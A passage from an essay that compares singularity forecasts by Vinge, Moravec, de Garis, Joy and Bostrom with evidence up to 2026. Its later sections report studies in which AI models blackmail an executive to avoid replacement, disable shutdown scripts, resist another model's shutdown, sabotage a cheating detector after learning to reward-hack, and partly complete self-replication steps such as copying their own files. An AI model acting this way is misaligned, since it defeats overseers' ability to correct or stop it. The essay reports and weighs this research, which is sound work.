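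The procedure is gradual so that there is no obvious moment when the patient dies and a copy begins, but this doesn't settle whether the patient survives. A surgeon who scanned each layer without removing it would have both a program and a living patient, with the same memories. Even if the program ran well, few patients would then agree to have their brains destroyed.

Kurzweil came to expect people and machines to merge through implants. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), treats AI mainly as a way to extend human abilities, as his company's reading machine for blind people had done since 1976. According to a promotional summary of his *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), people would start to have machine teachers, companions and lovers around 2020, and about ten years later information would flow straight into their brains. By then the difference between people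 and computers would be so unclear that people would believe machines that claimed to be conscious. If the merger worked, people would be as capable as the machines and would no longer need anyone to find them something useful to do. But those who could not get the implants, or did not want them, would be in the same position as the humans on Moravec's preserve.

The Australian writer Damien Broderick was more interested in what people would do with so much time. He called the event "the Spike", after the shape of a steeply rising curve, and wrote a book of that name in 1997. In Hanson's 1998 discussion, he noted that adults can learn the violin or a new language in middle age but seldom do, partly because their friends would mock it as a midlife crisis. He thought people with unlimited healthy years would take up such things, and that following the progress of science would become one of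 their great pastimes. Some people objected that life is sweet only because it ends. Broderick compared this to a prisoner's excuse for not trying to escape, and asked whether anyone is happy to be healthy only because somebody else has cancer.

### Vinge's two golden ages

Vinge's 1993 paper describes two golden ages, only one of which requires superintelligence. In the other, which he expected if hardware stopped improving, people have more technology than they can properly absorb. Vinge compared this to the future that Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist, had predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* (1969). Stent thought that the arts and sciences were running out of important things to do, and that comfort would weaken people's drive to do them. He expected a life of leisure and took Polynesia as his model. But Stent also said that the creation of more-than-human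 intelligence would upset his forecast.

In Vinge's own best case, progress continues because humans become their own successors. He hoped that their memory of where they came from would temper any injustice along the way. We now have cheap computing, free translation and better medicines, but these would fit either golden age, so we can infer little from them about which one is coming, if either is.

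The hopeful version of the singularity also depends on conditions that technology does not provide. People have to keep some control over the machines, or at least keep the machines' goodwill, and share what the machines produce. Vinge (2005) thought both would be easier in a soft takeoff, a transition that takes years, and found it very hard to be optimistic about one that took less than about 100 hours. He hoped amplifying human intelligence would let researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached. He also wanted this research to be public and to benefit as many people as possible, since humanity as a whole was "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

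Vinge worried that, even if all this went well, a mind that kept growing would lose its kinship with the person it started as. He granted that the later being would still contain everything the original had been. He compared the change to one theory of the origin of life, in which the first biological life grew up alongside a simpler, crystal-based form and eventually replaced it. Moravec's uploaded patient changes in a similar way. He speeds up his thinking ten thousandfold, finds his old friends tedious and alters his sense of boredom, until they complain that he has become more like a machine than a human.

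Chislenko answered in 1998 that people should think of themselves as processes rather than fixed things. Most of us already do to some extent, since few adults mourn the five-year-old they used to be. But the five-year-old didn't choose to grow up in order to live for ever. Vinge's worry is therefore a better objection to the promise of immortality than to the claim that such a future would be good.

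### What became of intelligence amplification

Engineers and scientists have since tried nearly all of Vinge's projects for intelligence amplification, so one can see how far they led.

His proposal for chess teams of a human and a computer worked for a while. Kasparov played the first well-known match of this kind in León, Spain, in 1998. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. They were better than their rivals at deciding which program to trust and when. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. Correspondence chess players are still allowed to consult programs, and nearly every game in recent world championship finals has been a draw.

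The same pattern appears outside chess. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The teams did better than either member on tasks where the human was stronger, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger. The systems tested are now several years old, but newer ones are the stronger partner at more tasks. If the pattern holds, teams of humans and machines will beat machines alone only for a time in each field, and Vinge's hope that amplification would let researchers keep up will get harder to fulfil.

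Vinge wanted people to have network access away from their desks, and he expected this to come easily because it made economic sense. He was right. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that about six billion people were online in 2025, most of them using phones. Vinge held that any improvement in access to information increases intelligence in some sense, and by that broad definition this is the most successful project on the list. But it has mostly changed what people can look up and has barely affected how fast they reason.

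The results for group software are mixed. Vinge imagined a team working as a single "combination organism" that could use every member's expertise without egos interfering. The Polymath Project came close to this in 2009, when the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help find a new proof of a known theorem. In 37 days, 27 people posted about 800 comments and found the main argument. Vinge also expected such software to make it easier for a group to concentrate than in a meeting. In offices, however, Microsoft reported in 2025 that its heaviest users got a meeting, email or message about every two minutes of the working day.

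He also thought decision-support programs were too much like oracles, and wanted users to guide them as well as receive answers. Users now guide chat assistants by correcting a draft or redirecting a search while it is under way. For art, he wanted to combine human taste and computer graphics more closely, and praised Karl Sims, who bred pictures on a computer by letting people pick the ones they liked. People use image generators similarly, by choosing among the results and asking for changes.

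Progress has been slowest on direct links to the brain, including the 100-bit-per-second link that Vinge had suggested for stroke victims. In 2023 Sean Metzger and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reported on a woman who could not speak after a stroke. An implant decoded her attempts at speech at 78 words per minute from a vocabulary of 1,024 words. A choice among 1,024 words carries at most 10 bits, so the link carried no more than 13 bits per second, and less than that because about a quarter of the words were wrong. It was still far faster than the device she normally used. Vinge was right that stroke patients would benefit from a slow link, and even an eighth of the speed he suggested was enough.

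Nobody has come near the million bits per second that Vinge hoped to send through the optic nerve. PRIMA, an implant that helped patients with damaged retinas read again in a trial reported in 2025, has 378 pixels, and it replaces lost sight without adding a new sense. His strangest suggestion, giving animal embryos extra sense paths, has had a first test. In 2025, Hao Sheng and colleagues in Jia Liu's laboratory at Harvard reported placing a soft mesh of electrodes on the developing brains of frog embryos. The tissue folded around the mesh as it grew, and the tadpoles developed normally. The mesh only recorded signals, so it did not give the animals any extra sense paths.

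### Jobs and output

Vinge expected automation to replace jobs at higher and higher levels as the singularity approached. A shrinking elite would do the truly productive work, and "true technological unemployment" would finally arrive. This would be good news in a golden age if people had some other income.

The predicted abundance has not arrived on a large scale so far. According to Census figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. McKinsey's survey that month showed that large firms are adopting AI faster, but only 37 per cent of respondents reported that it had any effect on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier.

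The clearest sign of trouble is among young people. In an August 2026 update of their study of American payroll data, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. A year earlier, they had reported a relative decline of 13 per cent. But the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". In 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on the hours or earnings of Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear change that year in the mix of jobs across the American economy.

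These findings can all be true. Workers in their early twenties in a few occupations are a small part of the labour force, and a firm that needs fewer people usually stops hiring before it dismisses anyone. Denmark may also differ from the United States. It is harder to tell whether AI caused the gap, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm, which strengthens their result but does not rule out every other cause.

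AI has increased programmers' activity much more than their output. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. Writing code was apparently not the main limit on how much useful software people got. Earlier, More had made a similar point about business computers.

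AI brings in very large sums for a business, but they are small compared with what Moravec's pension would require. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips for AI, had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, or about $12 for each person on Earth.

In a trial that Altman helped to fund, Eva Vivalt and colleagues studied 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years without conditions. The recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group and spent most of the extra time on leisure. This is closer to Moravec's picture of retirees than to Broderick's of violin students, but $1,000 a month for three years is not enough for most people to plan a new life.

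### Discoveries in mathematics and biology

Those who expected a golden age thought that research by machines would lead to much of the wealth and health they promised. AI systems have made the fastest progress in mathematics, where a computer can check many of the answers. In July 2025, the best systems scored about 5 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of test problems. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026. The set was corrected because 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, which human experts had written, contained errors.

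Research by an AI is harder to judge than its test answers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. One claims to prove a special family of cases of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem about geometric shapes. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A referee reading one manuscript a day would need almost two years, and mathematicians often spend months on a single difficult paper.

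Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the result is new or interesting, or that the formal statement means what its title suggests. Existing results have already been mistaken for new ones. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, explained that the model had found the solutions in existing papers he had not known about. Finding those papers was useful, but it was closer to a literature search than to a discovery.

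In biology the disputes have been more about credit. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the result is an example of Vinge's human and computer team, and it is hard to tell how much the computer contributed. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has a much clearer record. In 2020 its developers entered it in a blind contest in which the organisers compared its predictions with shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. Two of the developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

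### Assemblers, uploads and longer lives

Nobody has built Drexler's assembler. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that it was impossible because mechanical fingers would be too thick to place single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his design did not need such fingers, since enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules precisely. Later, in an updated edition of *Engines of Creation*, he complained that molecular manufacturing had been taboo in the United States for a decade, and blamed a popular misreading of the book. Governments still spent heavily on "nanotechnology", but the word had come to mean largely unrelated work on materials and small devices, according to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with Drexler (2015).

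Drexler eventually stopped using the word "nanotechnology". According to the Foundation for Economic Education, his book *Radical Abundance* (2013) calls the idea "atomically precise manufacturing" and describes a garage-sized factory that makes cars. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson wrote that little in *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book of 1992, was likely to be very wrong, but criticised him for going well beyond physical science in later work. An engineering analysis can correctly describe what a finished machine would do without showing how to build the first one.

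Some people expect superintelligence to fill that gap. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats living cells as a guide to what smarter machines could build at that scale. Protein design, which Drexler proposed in 1981 as a first step towards molecular machines, has advanced quickly with the help of AI. Researchers can now design proteins that do not occur in nature, but they cannot design a general-purpose factory made of them.

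Uploading is further away. In 1986 scientists published a nearly complete wiring map of a worm with 302 neurons, but nobody has yet produced a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A year later another group mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain; a human brain has about 1.5 million times that volume. Researchers made all these maps from thin slices of dead tissue, and nobody can do what Moravec's surgeon does to a living brain.

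Average life expectancy worldwide has risen by about eight years since Vinge gave his talk in 1993, mostly because fewer people die young. Even if it kept rising at that rate, it would take about a thousand years to reach the lifespans in the Culture. No one is verified to have lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at the age of 122. In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest.

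AI may help with particular diseases. A small trial published in 2025 tested rentosertib, a drug that the company Insilico Medicine developed using AI, in patients with a fatal lung disease. Over twelve weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by an average of 20 in the placebo group. But curing diseases one at a time would not produce the lifespans that Broderick and Banks described. Demographers estimate that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, because most people who die of cancer are old and would soon die of something else.

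## The extermination of humans as rivals

Writers who expected machines to destroy humanity gave different reasons. Some expected a machine to attack people because they threatened it, while others expected it to crowd them out without intending harm. Some thought arms races would produce machines with a drive to survive, and one thought people would kill each other over whether to build the machines. The differences matter because a precaution against one danger may not protect against another.

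### Machines that want to survive

The best-known case comes from James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), in which a computer called Skynet runs America's defences, becomes intelligent, concludes that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war to get rid of them. The 1991 sequel gives it a clearer motive. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, so it fires missiles at Russia to provoke a counterattack that will kill them.

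Neither film explains why a computer would resist being switched off. Animals avoid death because those that didn't left fewer offspring, but nobody breeds computers that way. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, offered an explanation in *March of the Machines* (1997). He argued that machines able to modify themselves would change in many ways, and that any that happened to develop a will to survive would be harder to switch off and so more likely to remain. Meanwhile, businesses would keep automating to save money, and armies would have to give their weapons more autonomy because rival armies were doing the same. He expected humans to become "merely an insignificant historical dot".

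But selection produces whatever traits the selector rewards. People have bred dogs for thousands of years, and most dogs obey. Warwick's argument works only where machines change and multiply without people choosing which ones to keep, which is most likely to happen in war. Reviewers also thought he read human motives into machines. John Durant, in the *New Statesman*, pointed to a passage where Warwick suggests that Deep Blue let Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing him in the first game that it was the better player.

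### Displacement without malice

Moravec expected machines to replace humans without hating them. In *Mind Children* (1988), he imagined the human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and explained this in evolutionary terms. He argued that genes once carried nearly everything one generation passed to the next. People now pass on far more as culture, much of it in libraries and computers, but culture still needs human bodies to sustain it. Machines are gradually taking over that work. Once they can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture can pass directly from machine to machine, and human DNA will no longer be needed. The full title of a chapter he published the next year, *Human Culture* (Moravec, 1989), describes this "genetic takeover" as already under way.

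Moravec gave a biological precedent in his book *Robot*, in a passage that alarmed Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Moravec wrote that South America once had marsupial versions of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama joined the continent to North America, placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems came south and eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market, competing robot industries would do the same to humans by driving the price of matter, energy and space beyond their reach. Taxes on the robot companies could prevent this, he wrote, "perhaps for a long while".

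Moravec's summary simplifies the fossil record, since South America's large marsupial-like predators seem to have died out before their northern counterparts arrived. But his point about prices doesn't depend on this example.

In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 magazine profile, Platt asked Moravec what would stop the robot companies from cheating on their taxes. Moravec proposed that law-abiding companies suppress the rogues, and agreed when Platt called the arrangement unstable. As an example of how it might fail, Moravec described a company that goes out of business and leaves its research division unsupervised in space, where the machines keep competing until they become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

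Moravec did not think of this as a catastrophe. The Futurist (1999) quotes him describing intelligent machines as children of our minds, which would learn our skills and share our values. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* includes an extract from an unfinished book in which an expanding bubble of computing machinery consumes everything in its path and simulates whatever it finds interesting. People might live on inside it without noticing, but their survival would then depend on remaining interesting to the machines. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, told Platt that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

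### War over whether to build them

Hugo de Garis, who designed artificial brains at a laboratory in Kyoto, expected the killing to start among humans. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he used "artilect", short for artificial intellect, to mean a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself. Such a machine would have no higher standard for judging changes to its most basic goals, so it might have to try changes at random and keep those that survived, as evolution does. Its attitude to humans could change too. If materials ran short, it might decide to remove "the 'hungriest' of the inferior species". Asimov's laws would not protect humans, because the machine could also alter those.

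Nobody could rule out in advance that artilects would exterminate humans, and de Garis thought this uncertainty would divide humanity. Cosmists would want to build artilects as the next stage of evolution and would consider it a cosmic crime not to. Terras, whom he later called Terrans, would want to forbid them whatever the consequences. He hoped for a world government strong enough to enforce a ban but doubted there would be one within 20 to 50 years. He also expected armies to insist on continuing the research in case the other side built smarter robot soldiers. He considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to do their work, but recognized that the artilects they built there might come back.

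A later essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, argues that the Terrans would try to exterminate the Cosmists to save the species, and that the Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. The essay starts from the roughly 200 million people who died for political reasons in the twentieth century. According to Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, de Garis expected a war in the second half of this century that might kill billions. His estimate is based on the power of future weapons and is little evidence of whether enough people would care to fight.

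De Garis continued to build artificial brains. *Hugo de Garis*, a profile on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, describes him as a "seething, bubbling mass of contradictions". Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, compared de Garis's vision of the future with Moravec's, in which machines in space would leave the Earth alone only for a time.

### Fates worse than extinction, and park benches

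Vinge thought extinction might not be the worst outcome, because machines might find a use for minds like ours. He expected a superintelligence to need human-level components to run devices or look after its own lower functions. Some would only process signals. Others might be very human-like, but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person of 1993 in a mental hospital. These components might also be the nearest thing to humans left.

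Vinge recalled that Good had proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", under which people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Vinge found the idea wonderful but admitted that its payoff was hard to explain, since being kind to weaker beings does not oblige stronger ones to be kind to you.

In Hanson's 1998 discussion, Bostrom argued against the idea that a mind chooses worthier goals as it becomes more intelligent. He described a superintelligence that had no animal drives and whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He saw nothing implausible in such a machine, although he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one. In a 2003 paper he used paperclips instead of benches and warned that well-meaning programmers might build one by mistake.

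Bostrom was attacking a view that Yudkowsky held. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky declared that his first allegiance was to the singularity: "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." He reasoned that superintelligent minds would be better than humans at working out what is good and more likely to act on it. If they exterminated someone, he argued, it would be for reasons the victim would accept if intelligent enough to follow them.

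He gave this up over the next few years. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he wanted developers to design a machine's motives deliberately, and in blog posts from 2008 he described his earlier faith in intelligence as a mistake that could have destroyed the world. By then he agreed with Bostrom that an extremely capable mind could pursue almost any goal. In a book chapter published the same year, he described a danger that doesn't depend on an AI hating humans or seeing them as rivals, since "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

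### Would machines have a reason to compete?

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 commentators, doubted that superintelligent machines would want to rule over people. He pointed out that Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that very intelligent beings may have neither the wish nor the ability to control everything others care about. Humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition, because they mostly occupy different niches. Machines might fill a niche humans hardly use, and people might benefit from them as they have from the *Penicillium* fungus.

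His example also shows the weakness of the argument. Doctors use penicillin to kill bacteria by the billion whenever their niche overlaps with ours. And most of the species that humans have wiped out were not our competitors. They lived in forests that people cleared to grow crops.

The economic objection is that machines would gain more from trading with humans than from conquering them, since war destroys goods and might end in defeat. A machine that can design 100 circuits or cook 10 meals in an hour gives up 10 circuits for every meal it cooks, while a person who can design one circuit or cook one meal in an hour gives up only one. Both gain if the machine designs only circuits and buys its meals from the person at five circuits each. This is the law of comparative advantage, which Sandberg cited in 1998 as a reason for advanced groups to trade with less advanced ones.

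Moravec's remark about prices is a reply to this, because the law guarantees people a gain from trade, but that gain may be too small to live on. Nobody will pay a person more for an hour's work than it costs to have another machine do it. People would also have to bid against machines for land. Drexler and his co-authors described an intensive greenhouse that needed 250 square metres to feed one person. In a sunny place, solar panels over the same area would supply about 10 kilowatts on average, enough to run about 17 of the graphics cards that match Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. If each card could do one person's job, the landowner would earn far more from the machines than from the greenhouse. No card can do that yet, but this is how machines would displace people without malice.

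Something similar happened to horses, which could still pull as much as ever when tractors replaced them. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people can vote and own shares in the companies that make the machines replacing them. Trade would therefore protect people only if their property rights held, and a machine strong enough to take everything easily would have less reason to respect those rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that they too would have something to lose from a conflict. The proposal would help only while neither side could win easily.

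### Joy's warning

Joy's essay appeared in *Wired* in April 2000 and brought these fears to a much larger public. He wrote that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology posed a danger that bombs do not, because they could copy themselves. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and protected information, but the new technologies would allow small groups to cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Joy had spent his career struggling to make software reliable, and he thought people overestimated their ability to design things.

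He was also disturbed to find some merit in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people with bombs. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society became too complicated to run without them and turning them off "would amount to suicide". Machines could gain control this way without anyone handing them power or losing it in a revolt.

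Joy cited two estimates of the risk. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction from all causes at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", an agreement not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons and the treaty of 1972 that followed. But the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty, secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Joy recognised that checking compliance would be difficult, and he wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and scientists willing to inform on violators.

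Brown and Duguid compared Joy's essay with the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. Neither has happened so far, but that is weak evidence about whether Joy's fears will come true. That June, Yudkowsky (2000) called the projections and remedies of both Joy and de Garis "so utterly unrealistic" that the two men seemed to be playing to the cameras. But in 2023 he took a position close to that of de Garis's Terrans, calling in an essay for *Time* for an international ban on large training runs and saying that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

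### Tests of self-preservation

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI systems resist being switched off. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's e-mail. In one scenario, the e-mails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent.

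The researchers had built the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way out, which weakens the small-scale resemblance to Skynet. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. Some models also acted harmfully when nobody threatened to replace them but the company's new direction conflicted with their assigned goal, so the threat of replacement cannot fully explain the behaviour.

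Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, used a simpler test. Its researchers gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In September 2025 they reported that several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown program despite instructions to allow the shutdown, in some cases in up to 97 per cent of runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had already examined an earlier version of the test. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the models they tried stopped resisting. Those models had apparently resisted because the shutdown would have kept them from completing the task.

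In 2026, Yujin Potter and colleagues at the University of California reported that models would also interfere with the shutdown of another model, although nobody had asked them to protect it. A wish to stay alive does not easily explain this. The models may have been imitating human loyalty, or stories about robots. Anthropic suggested in May 2026 that its own models had learned to blackmail from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. If so, *The Terminator* may have contributed a little to this behaviour. Anthropic also reported that its newer models no longer blackmailed anyone in the test. That is encouraging, but models have become better at recognising tests, and Claude Opus 4 behaved much better when it recognised one.

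### Copying themselves

Warwick's and Joy's machines would be dangerous largely because they could multiply. *RepliBench* (April 2025), by Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, tests how close current systems are to this. It divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's own files out of the developer's systems, installing them elsewhere, and keeping the copy running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. It could rent servers and steal files that had simple protection, but it struggled with the identity checks that some providers require and with setting up copies that would last.

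In a report that December, the institute put the success rate of the best models on such tests at about 60 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. It had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously, and it thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in the real world. The tests took place in simplified environments and mostly measured one step at a time. A model that has to complete four steps, with a 60 per cent chance at each, succeeds about 13 per cent of the time. A real failure might alert the people in charge, but if nobody noticed, many copies could make many attempts, and the low success rate would not be reassuring.

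### Arms races, dependence and war

Warwick was largely right about military pressure. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to the target, because jamming cuts the link to the operator. In February 2026 the American defence department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic challenged that decision in court. AI systems have, however, shown little sign of the will to survive that Warwick expected self-modifying machines to evolve. Developers still choose which models to keep, and they have a strong interest in keeping those that obey.

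Kaczynski's and Moravec's idea that humans could slowly lose control has new supporters. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines fill these roles, institutions could gradually stop serving human interests, even if each machine does what its owner wants. The jobs data so far are too weak to confirm or refute this. It would also be the hardest of these dangers to test in a laboratory, because no single system has to misbehave. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, shares Moravec's more cheerful attitude. He argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it.

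No war over AI has broken out, and de Garis did not expect one this early. Some strategists now take the possibility of a smaller conflict seriously. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state close to building superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by hacking and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. These rivals would fear another country's power at least as much as they fear the machines, so the conflict would be an ordinary arms race more than a clash between Cosmists and Terrans.

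### From rivals to mistaken goals

Bostrom's idea about park benches has turned out to be the most useful one from the period, mainly because of an argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued there that a machine with almost any goal has reasons to stay switched on, acquire resources and prevent changes to its goal, because each helps it achieve that goal. It needs no survival instinct to have these reasons. This argument supplies the motive that *The Terminator* left out, and it fits Palisade's results better than fear of death does.

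Bostrom had wondered who would choose to build a machine with such a goal. Developers of modern systems reward the behaviour they want during training rather than writing goals in directly, and a system may learn something else that earned the same rewards. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, for example by making a program report success before the tests had run. The model then behaved badly in situations unrelated to the tests. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but no longer misbehaved elsewhere.

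The attack on Hugging Face fits the same pattern, since the agents seem to have been acting mainly to raise their test score. These cases show that training can produce goals its designers did not intend, though not that a more capable system would kill anyone. In 1998, Bostrom thought it would take a serious mistake to produce such goals.

AI researchers disagree widely about how likely the worst outcome is. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median respondent said 5 per cent. Another group was asked only about such disasters caused by a failure to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The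 survey does show that the concern has spread beyond a few roboticists and novelists.

The survey also came before the tests described above, and expertise in building AI may not help much in forecasting its effects. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, Severin Field found that only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's argument. The least worried respondents tended to know least about such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to read them.

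## Machines that outgrow humans and leave

In the withdrawal scenario, machines soon have no use for people or for anything people own. Novelists described this outcome more often than engineers argued for it. Whether it would be harmless depends on why the machines leave, how far they go and whether any stay behind.

### The argument from speed

Vinge imagined a prisoner that thought a million times faster than its keepers. He used the difference in speed to argue that the prisoner would escape, but it also suggests that the prisoner would find talking to its keepers tedious. At that speed, a machine would experience about 2,700 years in one human day, and a question that took someone five seconds to ask would seem to it to last almost two months.

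Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, imagined a mind that experiences a year in every second, which is about thirty million times faster than ours. He also noticed that places seem further apart as minds speed up, because nothing travels faster than light and more subjective time passes while a message is on its way. For a mind a million times faster than ours, sending a message to the Moon and getting a reply would seem to take a month.

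But this only makes conversation slow, and a machine could easily cope by pausing while it waited or by leaving the talking to a small part of itself. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), an AI called Samantha compares life with her human partner to reading a book whose words are drifting apart, and she leaves. Yet she has earlier admitted to talking to 8,316 other people at the same time, so talking to him can't have taken much of her capacity. Today's chatbots compute when a message arrives and do nothing for that user until the next one, so they do not have to wait.

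A better reason for leaving would be that people had nothing interesting to say. Moravec expected superintelligent minds to have concerns as far from ours as ours are from those of bacteria. But he thought they might still think about us, since people sometimes think about bacteria and even study particular ones under a microscope. He suggested that a powerful enough mind might recall a human event in such detail that the people in it would be alive again. If such minds spent even a tiny part of their effort on the past, they would replay all of human history many times, so Moravec thought we were almost certainly living in a replay.

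### Departures in fiction

Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, published in full in Polish in 1981, consists mainly of lectures by a supercomputer descended from military machines. Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* reproduces the instructions for visitors, who must agree on a topic at least four weeks ahead and remember that Golem has no personality in any sense they would understand. Golem has more difficulty with language than with speed, because it can't put its thoughts in human terms without losing their meaning. Its audience shrinks, and people try to talk to it less often. Golem then falls silent and leaves its hardware behind, and nobody learns the reason.

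At the end of William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), two AIs merge and become the world's entire computer network. The hacker who helped them asks whether the new mind now runs the world, and it answers that things are no different. It has found another of its kind to talk to, through old radio signals from the Centauri system. It doesn't leave, and people carry on as before.

The survivors in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) have only an empty Earth as evidence of what happened to everyone else. Some blame an alien attack, and others think humanity killed itself. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the singularity notes that the novel only implies that one took place. If those who leave give no explanation, the people left behind can't easily tell whether they left or died out.

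In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge divided the galaxy into zones that allow different levels of intelligence. Superintelligent Powers live at the outer edge, while ordinary characters have their adventures further in. He told io9 that this turned the singularity into a matter of place instead of time. The plot is about a malevolent Power that attacks the civilisations further in.

According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Transcendence*, writers generally agree that nobody can understand beings who have passed beyond the human level. One of Vinge's characters becomes believable as a person only after he loses his connection to a Power. The entry also quotes the novelist Alfred Bester, who said that a story can build to a climax with nowhere left to go "except mystic". Novelists therefore had a storytelling reason to send superintelligences away, so the popularity of such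 departures in fiction is little evidence that real superintelligences would leave.

### Moving into space

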